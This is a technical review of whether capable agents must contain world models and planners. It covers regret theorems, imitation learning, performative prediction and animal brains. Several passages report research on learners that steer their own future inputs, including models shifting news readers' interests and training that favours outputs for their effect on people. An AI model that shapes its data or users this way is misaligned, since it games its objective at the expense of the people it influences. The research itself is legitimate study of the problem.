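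The proof treats each prediction as a bet. Suppose an agent must choose between bets L and R, which succeed with probabilities $u_L$ and $u_R$, and let *w* be the probability that it picks the worse one. If we measure regret as the fraction of the best achievable success rate that the agent misses, then

$$\text{regret} = w\cdot\frac{|u_L-u_R|}{\max(u_L,u_R)}.$$

If the bets succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, regret is 0.75 (0.6/0.8) times the probability of making the wrong bet. An agent with 3% regret can therefore make the wrong bet at most 4% of the time. A mistake adds less regret when the probabilities are closer, so with 0.55 and 0.45, the same 3% regret allows the wrong bet up to about 16% of the time.

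Nayebi applies this to the same kind of either-or goal, where the agent bets that an action will have a given result at most *k* times in *n* attempts, or more than *k* times. An agent that acts at random may have no clear switching point, so the method adds up its probabilities of betting on "more than *k*" across all values of *k*. If the agent's average regret over every transition and every *k* is $\bar\delta$, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

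$$\frac{t}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\bar\delta}{c}+O\!\left(\frac1n\right),\qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}},\qquad c=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

Call a bet clear if the better option's chance of success exceeds one half by at least γ, and close otherwise. We can choose any γ between 0 and 0.5. The first term allows for close bets, where regret hardly limits what the agent does. These become a smaller share of the bets as *n* grows. The second term allows for wrong choices on clear bets.

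With γ = 0.25, *t* is about 1.73 and *c* is about 0.67. If average regret is 2%, the second term is 0.03. The bound is then about 0.20 for *n* = 100 and about 0.05 for *n* = 10,000, leaving out the term of order 1/*n*. Going by the proof, that term adds about 0.035 in the first case and almost nothing in the second. Longer tasks lower the bound only up to a point, because the 0.03 from regret remains however large *n* is.

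An average error of 0.05 is also weak evidence of an accurate model when there are many states. The probabilities of an action's possible results add up to one, so in an environment with 20 states they average exactly 0.05, and a "model" that set them all to zero would meet the bound. In an environment with 100 states, an agent that always bet on "at most *k*" would have an average regret of about 1% or less, since most transitions are rare, and the model recovered from it would be all zeros. This constant policy exposes the same weakness that the Good Regulator Theorem had. To exclude it, average regret has to be well below one divided by the number of states. Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring some success on every goal, including those where "at most *k*" is a terrible bet.

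### Memory and partial knowledge

Real agents rarely see the full state of their environment, and Richens and colleagues left open what such agents must know. Two situations can look identical now but call for different actions because of what happened earlier. For example, a robot outside a closed door may have seen someone lock it a minute ago or leave it unlocked.

Nayebi shows that forgetting such differences increases an agent's regret. Suppose that a bet on "yes" succeeds with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another, although the latest observation is the same. If the agent's memory is identical in both cases, it must bet the same way in both. However it bets, its average regret over the two is at least 37.5%. If such pairs made up a tenth of the evaluation, an agent that distinguished none of them in memory would have an average regret of at least 3.75%, so an agent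 with 3% regret must distinguish some of them. Nayebi also requires the evaluation to include plenty of confident bets in both directions, which rules out an agent that always gives the same answer.

The agent only has to remember what the bets depend on. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so even perfect performance may not show which one is real. Yes-or-no bets also do not reveal exact probabilities, because an agent would make the same choice at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi recovers the probabilities by having the agent choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery with known odds, then varying those odds.

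*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem in a different way. It allows the agent to act at random and see only part of the environment, but still requires it to do reasonably well on every goal. The paper also shows that a set of simpler goals is enough to recover the model. For example, the agent might choose between aiming for three successes in a row and aiming for ten failures in a row. If *p* is the chance of success, the better choice depends on whether $p^3$ or $(1-p)^{10}$ is larger, and many such choices narrow down *p*.

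However, these proofs use strange goals that nobody trains a robot to pursue, such as pushing a door 10,000 times and betting on the total. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call such goals unnatural and instead study an agent that maximizes a single reward. They prove that if we know nothing about the environment beforehand, learning the agent's optimal policy gives us exactly $N\log_2 m$ bits of information about it, where *N* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so an agent can be perfect at one task and reveal very little about how its world works.

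*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) makes the requirement more realistic by limiting it to actions that will probably have their intended result, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. An agent that can plan long sequences of such actions must have an accurate model of their effects, but it doesn't need to model anything else. A language model that can plan long sequences of tool calls would therefore have to predict accurately what its tools do in ordinary use, but it might predict poorly what they do in unusual conditions.

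### From a world model to a planner

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent can have a world model without planning. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, with *n* set to 100, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and result, and 101 values of *k* for each, so Nayebi's test consists of 202,000 bets. The agent could keep the right answers in a table of about 25 kilobytes. A second table, with 400 entries, could list the action to take in each state to get to each destination. After looking up its bet, the agent would use the second table to reach the right state, take the required action there, and repeat these two steps until it had made 100 attempts.

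This agent would have no regret, and its bets would reveal every transition probability to within about 0.015. But it would never form a possible sequence of actions or evaluate its consequences, so it would not be planning under Bush and colleagues' definition. Likewise, the 46 bits in Harwood and colleagues' result are the amount needed to record one of five actions for each of 20 states, so a list of 20 habits holds all the information that their theorem requires.

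Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so a table could not cover them all. An agent that succeeded at every goal would have to work out its answers. It could store the 2,000 transition probabilities and use them to calculate which option was more likely to succeed. That would be much closer to planning, because it would involve evaluating the consequences of alternatives.

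This reply is good, but it also assumes that storage is limited. It is essentially Hubinger and colleagues' argument that limited capacity favours a general method over a list of answers. The theorems hold without that assumption, because their proofs use only a small set of goals, which an agent could memorize. They also place no limit on the agent's size. Researchers therefore have to look inside a network to find out whether it plans with its model, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network.

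Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning that an agent can't become general without learning how its environment works. Their conclusion is convincing if "model" means a body of information. It doesn't follow that developers must build in a separate model, or that training will produce a mechanism that uses one.

### Whether the knowledge has to be in one place

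Two of Nayebi's results seem at first to support opposite conclusions about centralization. One concerns tasks that fall into separate blocks, such as navigation and cooking. To have low regret overall, an agent must keep the distinctions that matter within each block. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, a name that suggests a collection of specialized parts rather than a central planner.

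However, the proof concerns only what the agent's memory as a whole can distinguish. A single shared memory that kept all the distinctions for navigation and cooking would satisfy it as well as two separate memories would. The guarantee is also weak for uncommon tasks. With an average regret of 2% and γ = 0.25, the memory may still merge histories that call for opposite bets in up to 12% of the cases in a block that makes up half of the tests. For a block that makes up only 5% of the tests, the guarantee sets no limit on these merges.

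The other result concerns lasting conditions that change which bets are best. Nayebi's example is an animal that has seen a predator. After the predator is out of sight, the animal should still forage in safer places and take a different route home, so it needs some lasting record of the danger. Nayebi compares such records to fear or alertness, which influence many kinds of behaviour. A single variable that adjusts both foraging and navigation would be a step towards centralization.

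But the theorem allows the animal to keep two records of the danger, one for foraging and one for finding its way home. Separate records would take more space and might become inconsistent, so a brain or a network might well use one for both, but that is again an argument from efficiency. A shared record of danger, like any shared representation, also would not amount to a shared planner.

Nayebi also proves that if two agents do well on the same tests and remember nothing beyond the distinctions the tests require, their memories must match except in how they encode the information. This tightly constrains what the agents remember, but not how they use it. One could run a single planner on its memory while the other used hundreds of separate routines. Khetarpal and colleagues' partial models also fit either arrangement, since an agent could combine them into one model or keep a different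 one for each kind of action. None of these theorems favours a central planner over many local mechanisms.

### Acting, or answering questions about actions

The theorems apply to any system that makes the right choices, including one that learned to make them by predicting. In Nayebi's treatment of partly hidden environments, the agent only reports a bet, which has no effect on the environment, and the environment then runs through a sequence of actions fixed in advance. A passive system that could predict whether a given sequence of actions would lead to a given result would pass this test as easily as an agent.

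Cifuentes similarly noticed that, after its first move, an agent can optimally pursue the goals that Richens and colleagues use by moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the right state and take the right action. It only has to judge at the start which of two outcomes is more likely. The theorem therefore measures knowledge about actions, and hardly tests whether the agent can choose a good sequence of them. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The result could also fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true state.

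In their experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents on trajectories with random actions, so the agents' choices had no influence on their training data. The agents still became competent enough at long goals for the method to recover a good model from them.

Learning to predict recordings can supply this kind of knowledge because they often include actions and their results. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a policy and a world model as two ways of using the same joint distribution over actions and observations. A policy imitates behaviour by predicting the next action from what came before, while a world model predicts the next observation from an action. Text contains many actions and observations, so a language model is trained on both kinds of prediction when it learns to predict the next word.

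Khetarpal and colleagues used a pretrained language model to help a simulated robot move blocks close together. The model suggested which actions were possible and predicted their results, and separate software planned by searching through those predictions. With three blocks, the search never found a rewarding state within its limit of four simulations when it considered every action. When it considered only the actions the model had suggested, it needed 2.75 simulations on average.

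Training by reward might even select for a less complete world model than prediction does. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* describes a current dispute in which one side holds that reward preserves only the information a policy needs, so a faithful model has to come from predicting observations. Harwood and colleagues' 46 bits show how little information a single reward can require. A wide variety of tasks would require more, but so would predicting a wide variety of recordings.

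Acting does have an advantage when recordings are misleading. People tend to carry umbrellas when rain is forecast. A predictor that could see the umbrellas but not the forecasts would learn that umbrellas precede rain, and might wrongly conclude that picking one up makes rain more likely. An agent that picked up umbrellas on random days would soon learn that it doesn't. In the fully observed environments that Richens and colleagues study, the forecast would be part of the visible state, so a predictor could learn the same probabilities from a long enough recording that included every action as an agent could learn by acting. Acting should therefore matter most where the causes of recorded actions are hidden, or where the recordings leave out actions that the agent will need.

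## What changes when a model's outputs shape its later inputs

A predictor trained on recordings of people with umbrellas may wrongly learn that umbrellas cause rain. A model trained to copy people can make a related mistake by treating its own actions as evidence of facts it hasn't observed, because the people in its data often acted on information that the recordings leave out.

### An imitator that takes itself for an expert

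Suppose one of two levers, chosen at random each round, pays out, and an expert who knows which one always pulls it. A model trains on thousands of recorded rounds, which show the pulls and the payouts but not what the expert knows. It learns that the expert pulls each lever half the time and that every pull pays out. When the expert in a new recording pulls the left lever, the model is right to predict a payout, because the expert's pull is evidence that the left lever is the one that pays out.

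When the model pulls a lever itself, it follows the probabilities it has learned, so it picks at random. Its pull then appears in its input just as an expert's would, so the model predicts a payout with certainty, although the true chance is one half. More recordings would not help, since every one would show a pull that paid.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analysed this error, which they call self-delusion, with two boxes that hold a prize and a frog. Their remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(*a*), instead of as an observation. With *w* for the lever that pays, *a* for the pull and *r* for the result, the two ways of updating are

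$$P(w \mid a, r) \propto P(r \mid a, w)\,P(a \mid w)\,P(w), \qquad P(w \mid \mathrm{do}(a), r) \propto P(r \mid a, w)\,P(w).$$

The factor $P(a \mid w)$ is the probability that an expert who knew *w* would make this pull. It belongs in the calculation only if an expert made the pull. If the model made the pull itself, the calculation should omit the factor, which leaves the odds at fifty-fifty until the result arrives.

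The error can survive contrary evidence. In another example, Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms and a less reliable expert, who pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. Suppose an imitator pulls arm 3 and loses. If it counts the pull as an expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, by six. The loss then divides them by three, so the odds double even though the imitator lost. In three sample runs of 20 pulls, imitators that counted their own pulls as evidence settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice. In three runs where imitators treated their pulls as interventions, they were mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

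One proposed way to train a model that updates correctly is "counterfactual teaching". The model predicts the expert's next action, then takes an action of its own. The watching expert reveals what they would have done, and training moves the prediction towards that answer, while the model's memory keeps the action it actually took and what followed. This requires an expert who is available during training. With recordings alone, the problem is open in general, because once the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next.

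Self-delusion disappears if the model can see whatever the expert's choice depended on. Both players in Go see the whole board, so self-delusion was presumably a minor problem for the AlphaGo network that learned from human moves. Text is harder because writers know much that they don't write down. The paper gives the example of a fast-food chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, then relies on its own sentence as if it came from someone who had read the menu.

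Unlike a passive predictor, a model that acts must therefore distinguish its own outputs from the rest of its input. But labeling each input as its own or not would be enough, and a model could do that without planning.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Imitators can also fail even when the expert has no hidden knowledge. A good driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so recordings of good drivers contain few examples of steering back. An imitator that drifts slightly is then in a situation it has hardly trained on, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

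*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the size of the effect. Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and the loss at each step of a task is at most 1. Over *T* steps, the imitator's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$, because there are *T* chances to make the first mistake and each mistake can spoil up to *T* later steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the extra loss can be as high as 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later steps.

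If ε is instead the error rate in situations the imitator itself gets into, the extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where *u* is the most one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could limit the damage to five steps' worth, *u* is 5 and the bound in the same example is 0.5. When mistakes are irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears.

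The DAgger algorithm reduces an imitator's error rate in the situations it reaches by acting. DAgger trains a first imitator on recordings of the expert, lets the imitator act, and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the imitator reached. It adds those answers to the data, trains again on everything, and repeats. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros.

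DAgger and counterfactual teaching both ask an expert to comment on the learner's own trajectories. DAgger does this to correct drift, which a perfect copy of the expert driver would not have, whereas counterfactual teaching addresses delusions that would remain even if the learner copied the lever expert's behaviour perfectly. DAgger also shows that closed-loop training may demand little of the learner. The learner driver needs a habit of steering left when the right-hand edge is close, and the expert can do any planning.

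### Learning from recorded experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a passive predictor can still learn to discover causes under certain conditions. They built environments of five variables, A to E, in which some variables influenced others in a pattern that changed every episode. An agent had five steps to experiment by setting variables to high or low values and observing what happened to the rest. It then had to make one chosen variable as large as possible.

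The agent learned only by copying an expert program, which tested each variable in turn, inferred the influences and picked the best action. The training episodes covered 1,277 possible patterns, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. In the test episodes, E depended mainly on D, yet the agent still earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

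This success depended on a variety of training patterns and on the chance to experiment. The agent generalized less well with 428 patterns and did poorly with 195. Agents that had no experimental phase, or could watch the variables but not set them, performed much worse.

A language model could do something similar. The team gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, a game in which the rewarded object was the odd one out in colour, shape or texture. The model could alter objects to find out which feature counted. In the four example games in its prompt, the feature that counted was always one of the same two, and the model then had to play a game where the third counted. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

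The conflict with Ortega and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because Lampinen's expert begins each episode as ignorant as the agent and finds out what it needs through experiments that appear in the recording. Its choice of experiments reflects no private knowledge, so the agent loses nothing by treating its own experiments the same way. Similarly, in the lever problem, an imitator could safely copy recordings of someone who tries the left lever, gets nothing and switches to the right. The important conditions are that the data contain interventions and their results, and that the model can intervene when its turn comes.

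Lampinen and colleagues expect models with some active training to have more robust strategies than models trained only passively. Their experiments compare behaviour, so they don't show whether the agent planned its final action, as the expert program it copied did. They do show that a model can learn a general strategy for acting without acting during training, which weakens the case that only acting selects for such a strategy.

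### Predictors whose outputs return as training data

Language models can affect the world because people publish what they write. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar had argued in a reply to janus that this could push a predictor towards agency. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov later made the argument in *Predictive Minds* (2023) using active inference, a theory from neuroscience that brains work to reduce the difference between the sensations they predict and the ones they get. They can do this by revising the prediction or by changing the world. Someone who expects warm hands but has cold ones can update the expectation or put on gloves.

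The argument applied to language models is roughly this:

1. Training reduces a language model's prediction error.
2. The model's outputs change the world of text, through web pages, other software, and users who carry out its plans or repeat its ideas.
3. Some of that text becomes training data for later models.
4. Prediction error can then fall because the text has moved towards the model as well as because the model has moved towards the text.
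5. As this loop gets tighter, models will become more agentic and learn to change the world to match their predictions.

Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways that models' outputs can feed back into their inputs, from the loosest loop to the tightest. A new model can train on web pages that an old one wrote, developers can fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or a model can learn continuously from its own outputs and the replies. They also expect a tighter loop to make a model more aware of itself, much as a person looking at dozens of security-camera feeds could wave a hand to find the one that shows them.

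The last step is the weak one. Even if changes to the world could reduce prediction error, training won't necessarily find those changes.

### When training can exploit the loop

Research on performative prediction, where a prediction affects the thing it predicts, makes this precise. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write $D(\theta)$ for the data that result from deploying a model with weights θ. The loss after deployment is

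$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big].$$

The weights appear twice, so there are two ways to lower the loss. A model can fit the current data better, which they call learning, or shift the data towards something easier to predict, which they call steering. If we differentiate, each gets its own term:

$$\nabla \mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; z)\big]}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big]}_{\text{steering}},$$

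where $p_\theta(z)$ is the probability of the data *z* after deployment. The steering term has the same form as the policy gradient in RL, with the loss as a negative reward. Ordinary training computes only the learning term, because it takes the data as given. Developers can collect new data after each deployment and retrain as often as they like, and the steering term will still be missing.

Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes people will watch a video, and shows videos with higher predictions more prominently. The average watch time is 10 minutes plus half the prediction, and its variance is 100 minus twice the prediction, because prominent videos draw steadier viewers. Starting from a prediction of 0, repeated retraining gives 10, then 15, then 17.5, and approaches 20, where the prediction equals the average. The expected squared error there is 60. A prediction of 24 would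 be too high by 2 minutes, but it would reduce the variance enough to lower the error to 56. Retraining settles at 20 instead, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a stable point, where the model is the best fit to the data it has caused.

Stable points can still be harmful. If forecasting a bank run would cause one and forecasting calm would prevent it, either forecast would be accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence events, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. A predictor can therefore do damage through its influence even if training didn't select it for steering.

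Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods produce learners that steer their own later inputs. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would improve the learner's score but the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. In one test, a learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so the best prediction for each on the current step is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one quantity removes all the variation from the other on the next step. Learners trained with plain gradient descent almost never did this.

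Adding population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, changed the result. Learners often began to accept lower accuracy now in exchange for later data that was easier to predict, especially in large populations. Population-based training compares learners after their earlier predictions have affected their later data, so it can favour a behaviour that gradient descent on each step can't.

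Agents can also learn to influence their later inputs without an outer loop. The team had agents play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move, where cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point next round. The agents were meant to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should never have cooperated. With Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates the value of each action, three of five agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its moves usually cooperates right after cooperating, so Q-learning credited the current move with the reward from the previous one.

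Krueger and colleagues largely removed the effect in these small tests by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This method did not work well in their simulation of a news site, where population-based training improved accuracy but also shifted readers' interests further.

For language models, this suggests that the tightness of the loop matters less than Kulveit and colleagues think. The tiny predictor learned continuously from data it could influence, which is the tightest loop on their list, yet it did not learn to steer that data under plain gradient descent. RL on conversations is different because it rewards the model for what its outputs lead to. Developers may also supply a slow outer loop if they compare deployed versions and build on the one with the best results. Text can spread without any such comparison. If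 people copy a model's way of explaining logarithms, later models will see it more often and learn it. This selection acts on the text, favoring explanations people like to copy, and can work without a planner.

Exploiting a feedback loop does not require planning either. The learner in the prediction test consisted of two adjustable numbers. When it steered its later inputs, it did so only by having a number above 0.5, which population-based training had found by search.

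Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a further reason to doubt that loops simply amplify a model's own tendencies. In the simplest case, the outcome is a mixture of a stable signal $f^*$, such as the quality of a video, and the last model's prediction $f_t$. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta},$$

where α and β are the strengths of the signal and of the model's influence. If α is 1, β is 2 and there is no penalty, the old prediction's contribution doubles every round. With a penalty of 4, it shrinks to 40% of its size each round, and the predictions converge on a third of the stable signal, whatever the first model predicted. Hardt extends the analysis to language models that retrain on mixtures of real and generated text.

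The result assumes that the best new prediction is a linear function of the old one, which isn't true in the bank run example. Influence can also vary between items. If two videos are equally good but the site's predictions affect only one of them, with a β of 0.8, a model retrained without a penalty will eventually rate that video five times as high as the other.

### Models trained on their own text

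*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compares two copies of one language model. One trains repeatedly on text that its previous version generated, while the other gets the same amount of training on fresh human text, to control for the changes that any further training causes. The generated text goes straight back into training without readers who could react to it, so the model has no outside world to influence. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds users who react to the outputs. In its framework, a model's outputs shape what users like, and their preferences then determine which outputs the next version trains on. Training can therefore favour outputs for their effects on people.

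Ortega's remedy requires models to tell their own text from other text, and more is known about whether they can. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, or how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the next token. They gave five post-trained models answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the other models. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B did not show this difference. The effect was roughly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

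The effect did not require a closed loop in training. In OLMo-3 32B, which has public checkpoints from several stages of training, it appeared after supervised training on example answers, though only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between pairs of answers extended it to other positions, and RL then widened the gap. Neither the supervised stage nor the preference stage trained the model on its own fresh outputs. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that repeated training on one character's answers may make a model more confident in that role, and that unsurprising text then makes it more confident still.

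The researchers also found something like a record of what the model was going to say. When asked to think of a food, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct tended to choose from the same few, and it could often report when someone else had written the start of its answer. The researchers let it answer freely, then replaced its stored activity for the question with activity from a question about haggis. The model then reported that its own answer had been planted. They could produce this error in all eight subject areas they tried. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models also tend to disown words that a user has put in their answers.

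Ortega and colleagues compare their remedy to the way the brain sends a copy of each movement command to its sensory areas, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. A stored intention that a model compares with its output could similarly help it recognize its own text, but the model must also stop treating that text as evidence about the world. Lower entropy on a model's own answers might mean that it can predict what it will write, or that it is still treating its earlier text as evidence.

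## Movement and central brains in animals

An animal's actions affect what it senses next, and evolution favours nervous systems whose actions lead to survival and offspring. If acting selects for a central planner, animals are an obvious place to look for one. The weaker claim that brains exist to control movement is already popular. Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The social origins of consciousness*, note that on many accounts modern neurons evolved because early animals had to coordinate muscles across larger bodies. Sponges fit this idea, since they have no neurons and hardly move.

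### The sea squirt's brain

The favourite example is the sea squirt, which starts life as a swimming tadpole and then attaches itself permanently to a surface. In the popular story, retold on the blog NeuroDojo (2010), the settled animal eats its brain because it no longer needs it. If the story were true, it would be close to an ideal experiment, in which an animal loses the ability to travel and its brain disappears.

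Most of the larval neurons in *Ciona*, a sea squirt, die during metamorphosis, but a few survive, and the larva also carries undeveloped cells that go on to build an adult nervous system. In *Specification and survival of post-metamorphic branchiomeric neurons in a non-vertebrate chordate*, Gigante, Piekarz and colleagues (2024) traced some larval neurons by making them produce a protein that glows green until a flash of light turns it red. They turned the protein red before metamorphosis and later found red cells in the young adult's brain. These cells probably become the neurons that control the tiny beating hairs that move water through the adult's gills.

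The nervous system that the larva loses is tiny, with 177 neurons in the brain and nerve cord, according to Ryan, Lu and Meinertzhagen (2016) in *The CNS connectome of a tadpole larva of Ciona intestinalis (L.)*. An earlier post on the same blog, NeuroDojo (2008), quotes the biologists Mackie and Burighel, who say adult brains are roughly ten times the size of larval ones. The adult also uses its brain. It contracts its siphons (the openings that take in and expel water) and releases eggs and sperm in response to changes in light, according to *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks*. Its rebuilt nervous system also regulates feeding and digestion, as *The nervous system of the adult ascidian Ciona intestinalis Type A* describes.

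The adult sea squirt no longer swims, yet its brain is bigger than the tadpole's. This is a problem for the view that brains are for locomotion, but it is compatible with the broader claim that brains are for controlling the body, because the adult is much larger than the millimetre-long tadpole and has its own muscles and water currents to manage. The brain changes through a developmental programme that evolution shaped for both stages of life, not because the animal learns from experience that it needs a different one. Neither brain has to plan to do any of the things described here.

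### Why one body might favour a central switch

An animal's drives have to share one body. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, imagine an animal with separate systems for feeding, drinking and escaping. All three can be active at once, but the animal can't use its legs to approach food and run from a predator at the same time. It needs a way to settle the conflict quickly, stop the losing systems from disturbing the winner's movements, and avoid switching back and forth when two needs are about equally urgent.

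One solution is a fixed ranking in which, for example, escaping always overrides feeding. Some robots work this way, but a good ranking becomes hard to find as the number of behaviours grows. Another solution is for every system to inhibit every other, so that the most active one silences the rest. With *n* systems, each needs a link to the other *n* − 1, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) links in total. A third solution is a central switch, with one link from each system and one link back, which makes 2*n* links.

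Three competing systems need six links whether they inhibit each other directly or connect through a central switch. With ten systems, mutual inhibition needs 90 links and a central switch needs 20. Adding an eleventh takes another 20 links with mutual inhibition but only two with a switch. Since nerve fibres take energy to run, Redgrave and colleagues expect evolution to favour the switch when the competing systems are spread across the brain. A separate switch also makes it easier for one behaviour to evolve without upsetting the balance between the others.

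The count leaves out the wiring inside the switch, which still has to compare the signals it receives. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that it compares them partly through mutual inhibition, so some of the links that the switch saves reappear inside it. But those links are short, and the switch mainly saves long-distance wiring.

They propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, are such a switch. The basal ganglia constantly inhibit the brain regions that produce movement. When one system's signal is strong enough to win, the basal ganglia lift the inhibition on that system and maintain or increase it on the others. Experiments on rats fit this proposal. When researchers used drugs to remove the inhibition from a region that turns the head and body, the rats seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and trying to bite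 it.

A switch like this centralizes the choice of action, but it doesn't plan. It compares how strong the signals are now and doesn't need to predict what feeding or fleeing would lead to. One of the signals could come from a planner, but the switch would work the same way if they all came from reflexes. It also wouldn't make every choice. Redgrave and colleagues think selection happens throughout the brain, much of it without any specialized switch.

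Making good choices doesn't require a switch either. *Decision-making and action selection in insects* (Barron, Gurney and colleagues, 2015) reviews models in which evidence for each option builds up until one option reaches a threshold. Decisions are provably suboptimal if the evidence for each option builds up independently, but they can be close to optimal if the options inhibit one another. Several wiring patterns achieve this about equally well. Competing systems therefore have to interact to choose well, but they can do so without a centre, and the main argument for having one is that it saves wiring.

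That argument is weaker for artificial neural networks. A standard layer already connects every unit to every unit in the next layer, and a link between distant units requires no more resources than any other. The conflict over a shared body has a closer parallel. A passive predictor that is unsure how a text continues can give two continuations a probability of 50% each, and its performance doesn't suffer because it leaves the choice open. An agent that keeps alternating between two ways of fixing a program may finish neither. Acting may therefore create a pressure to commit to one option that is absent in prediction, but a switch that tends to stick with its last choice could be enough to meet that pressure.

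### Five ways to organize a nervous system

*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) gives a broader account of how brains became centralized and when they began to predict. It sorts nervous systems into five types by the route information takes from the senses to the muscles.

| Type | Example | How information flows | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Hydra, a small relative of jellyfish | Through local links in a net spread across the body | Getting used to a repeated stimulus, and simple associations |
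| Centralized | Flatworms and nematodes | From the senses to a brain and out to the body, mostly in one direction | Coordinating the whole body and combining several senses |
| Recurrent | Insects | In loops, so that later steps influence earlier ones | Working memory and elementary prediction of an action's results |
| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives | Through many loops that run in parallel and interact | Detailed prediction over several timescales |
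| Reflective | Humans | Through routes that the brain can itself represent and change | Language and new mental procedures |

The brains in the centralized group do little that resembles planning. A nematode's brain sets priorities for the whole body, but information mostly passes straight through it from sensing to movement, with some feedback connections. In this respect it roughly resembles AlphaGo's network used without search. According to Barron and colleagues, only recurrent brains and those that evolved later can predict an action's results, and recurrent brains do so only in an elementary form. If they are right, animals had central control long before they could plan.

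The basal ganglia evolved before the cerebral cortex, according to Coizet, Al Tannir and colleagues (2023) in *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape*. Barron and colleagues attribute mammals' improved ability to predict the results of actions to the later growth of the prefrontal cortex. So if the basal ganglia are a central switch, that switch evolved before the most elaborate planning.

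Experiments on flatworms suggest what a simple central brain contributes. Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?*, describes how the marine flatworm *Notoplana* eats. If food touches the worm near its rear, the worm grips it, swings its front end round to take hold of it, and passes it to the mouth. It stops when it is full. A worm without a brain passes the food along its underside straight to the mouth, without turning, and keeps doing so after its gut is full. When researchers left the brain in place but cut the main rear nerves on one side, the worm fed normally on the uncut side and like a brainless worm on the cut side. The brain therefore seems to coordinate reflexes that local circuits can perform on their own, and to stop them when necessary.

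Prescott and a colleague also built a robot to reproduce the looping trails that some early animals left on the sea floor. The robot laid a strip of paper behind it and used light sensors on both sides to follow the strip without crossing it. When both sides were active, they sent conflicting commands and the robot went off course. The pair fixed this with a mechanism that gave one side control of the motors and swapped sides every thirty seconds. The robot then produced neat back-and-forth trails much like the fossil trails. Having a left and a right side was enough to create a need for central arbitration, which a timer could meet.

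Barron and colleagues explain the changes between types mainly by efficiency and robustness. A central hub reduces the resources needed to add new connections, as Redgrave and colleagues also argue. A recurrent network can run the same cells several times instead of adding more layers. Such savings matter because brains use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy. At first, such a change may only have let an animal do the same things more efficiently. New abilities came later, because the new arrangement made them easier to evolve.

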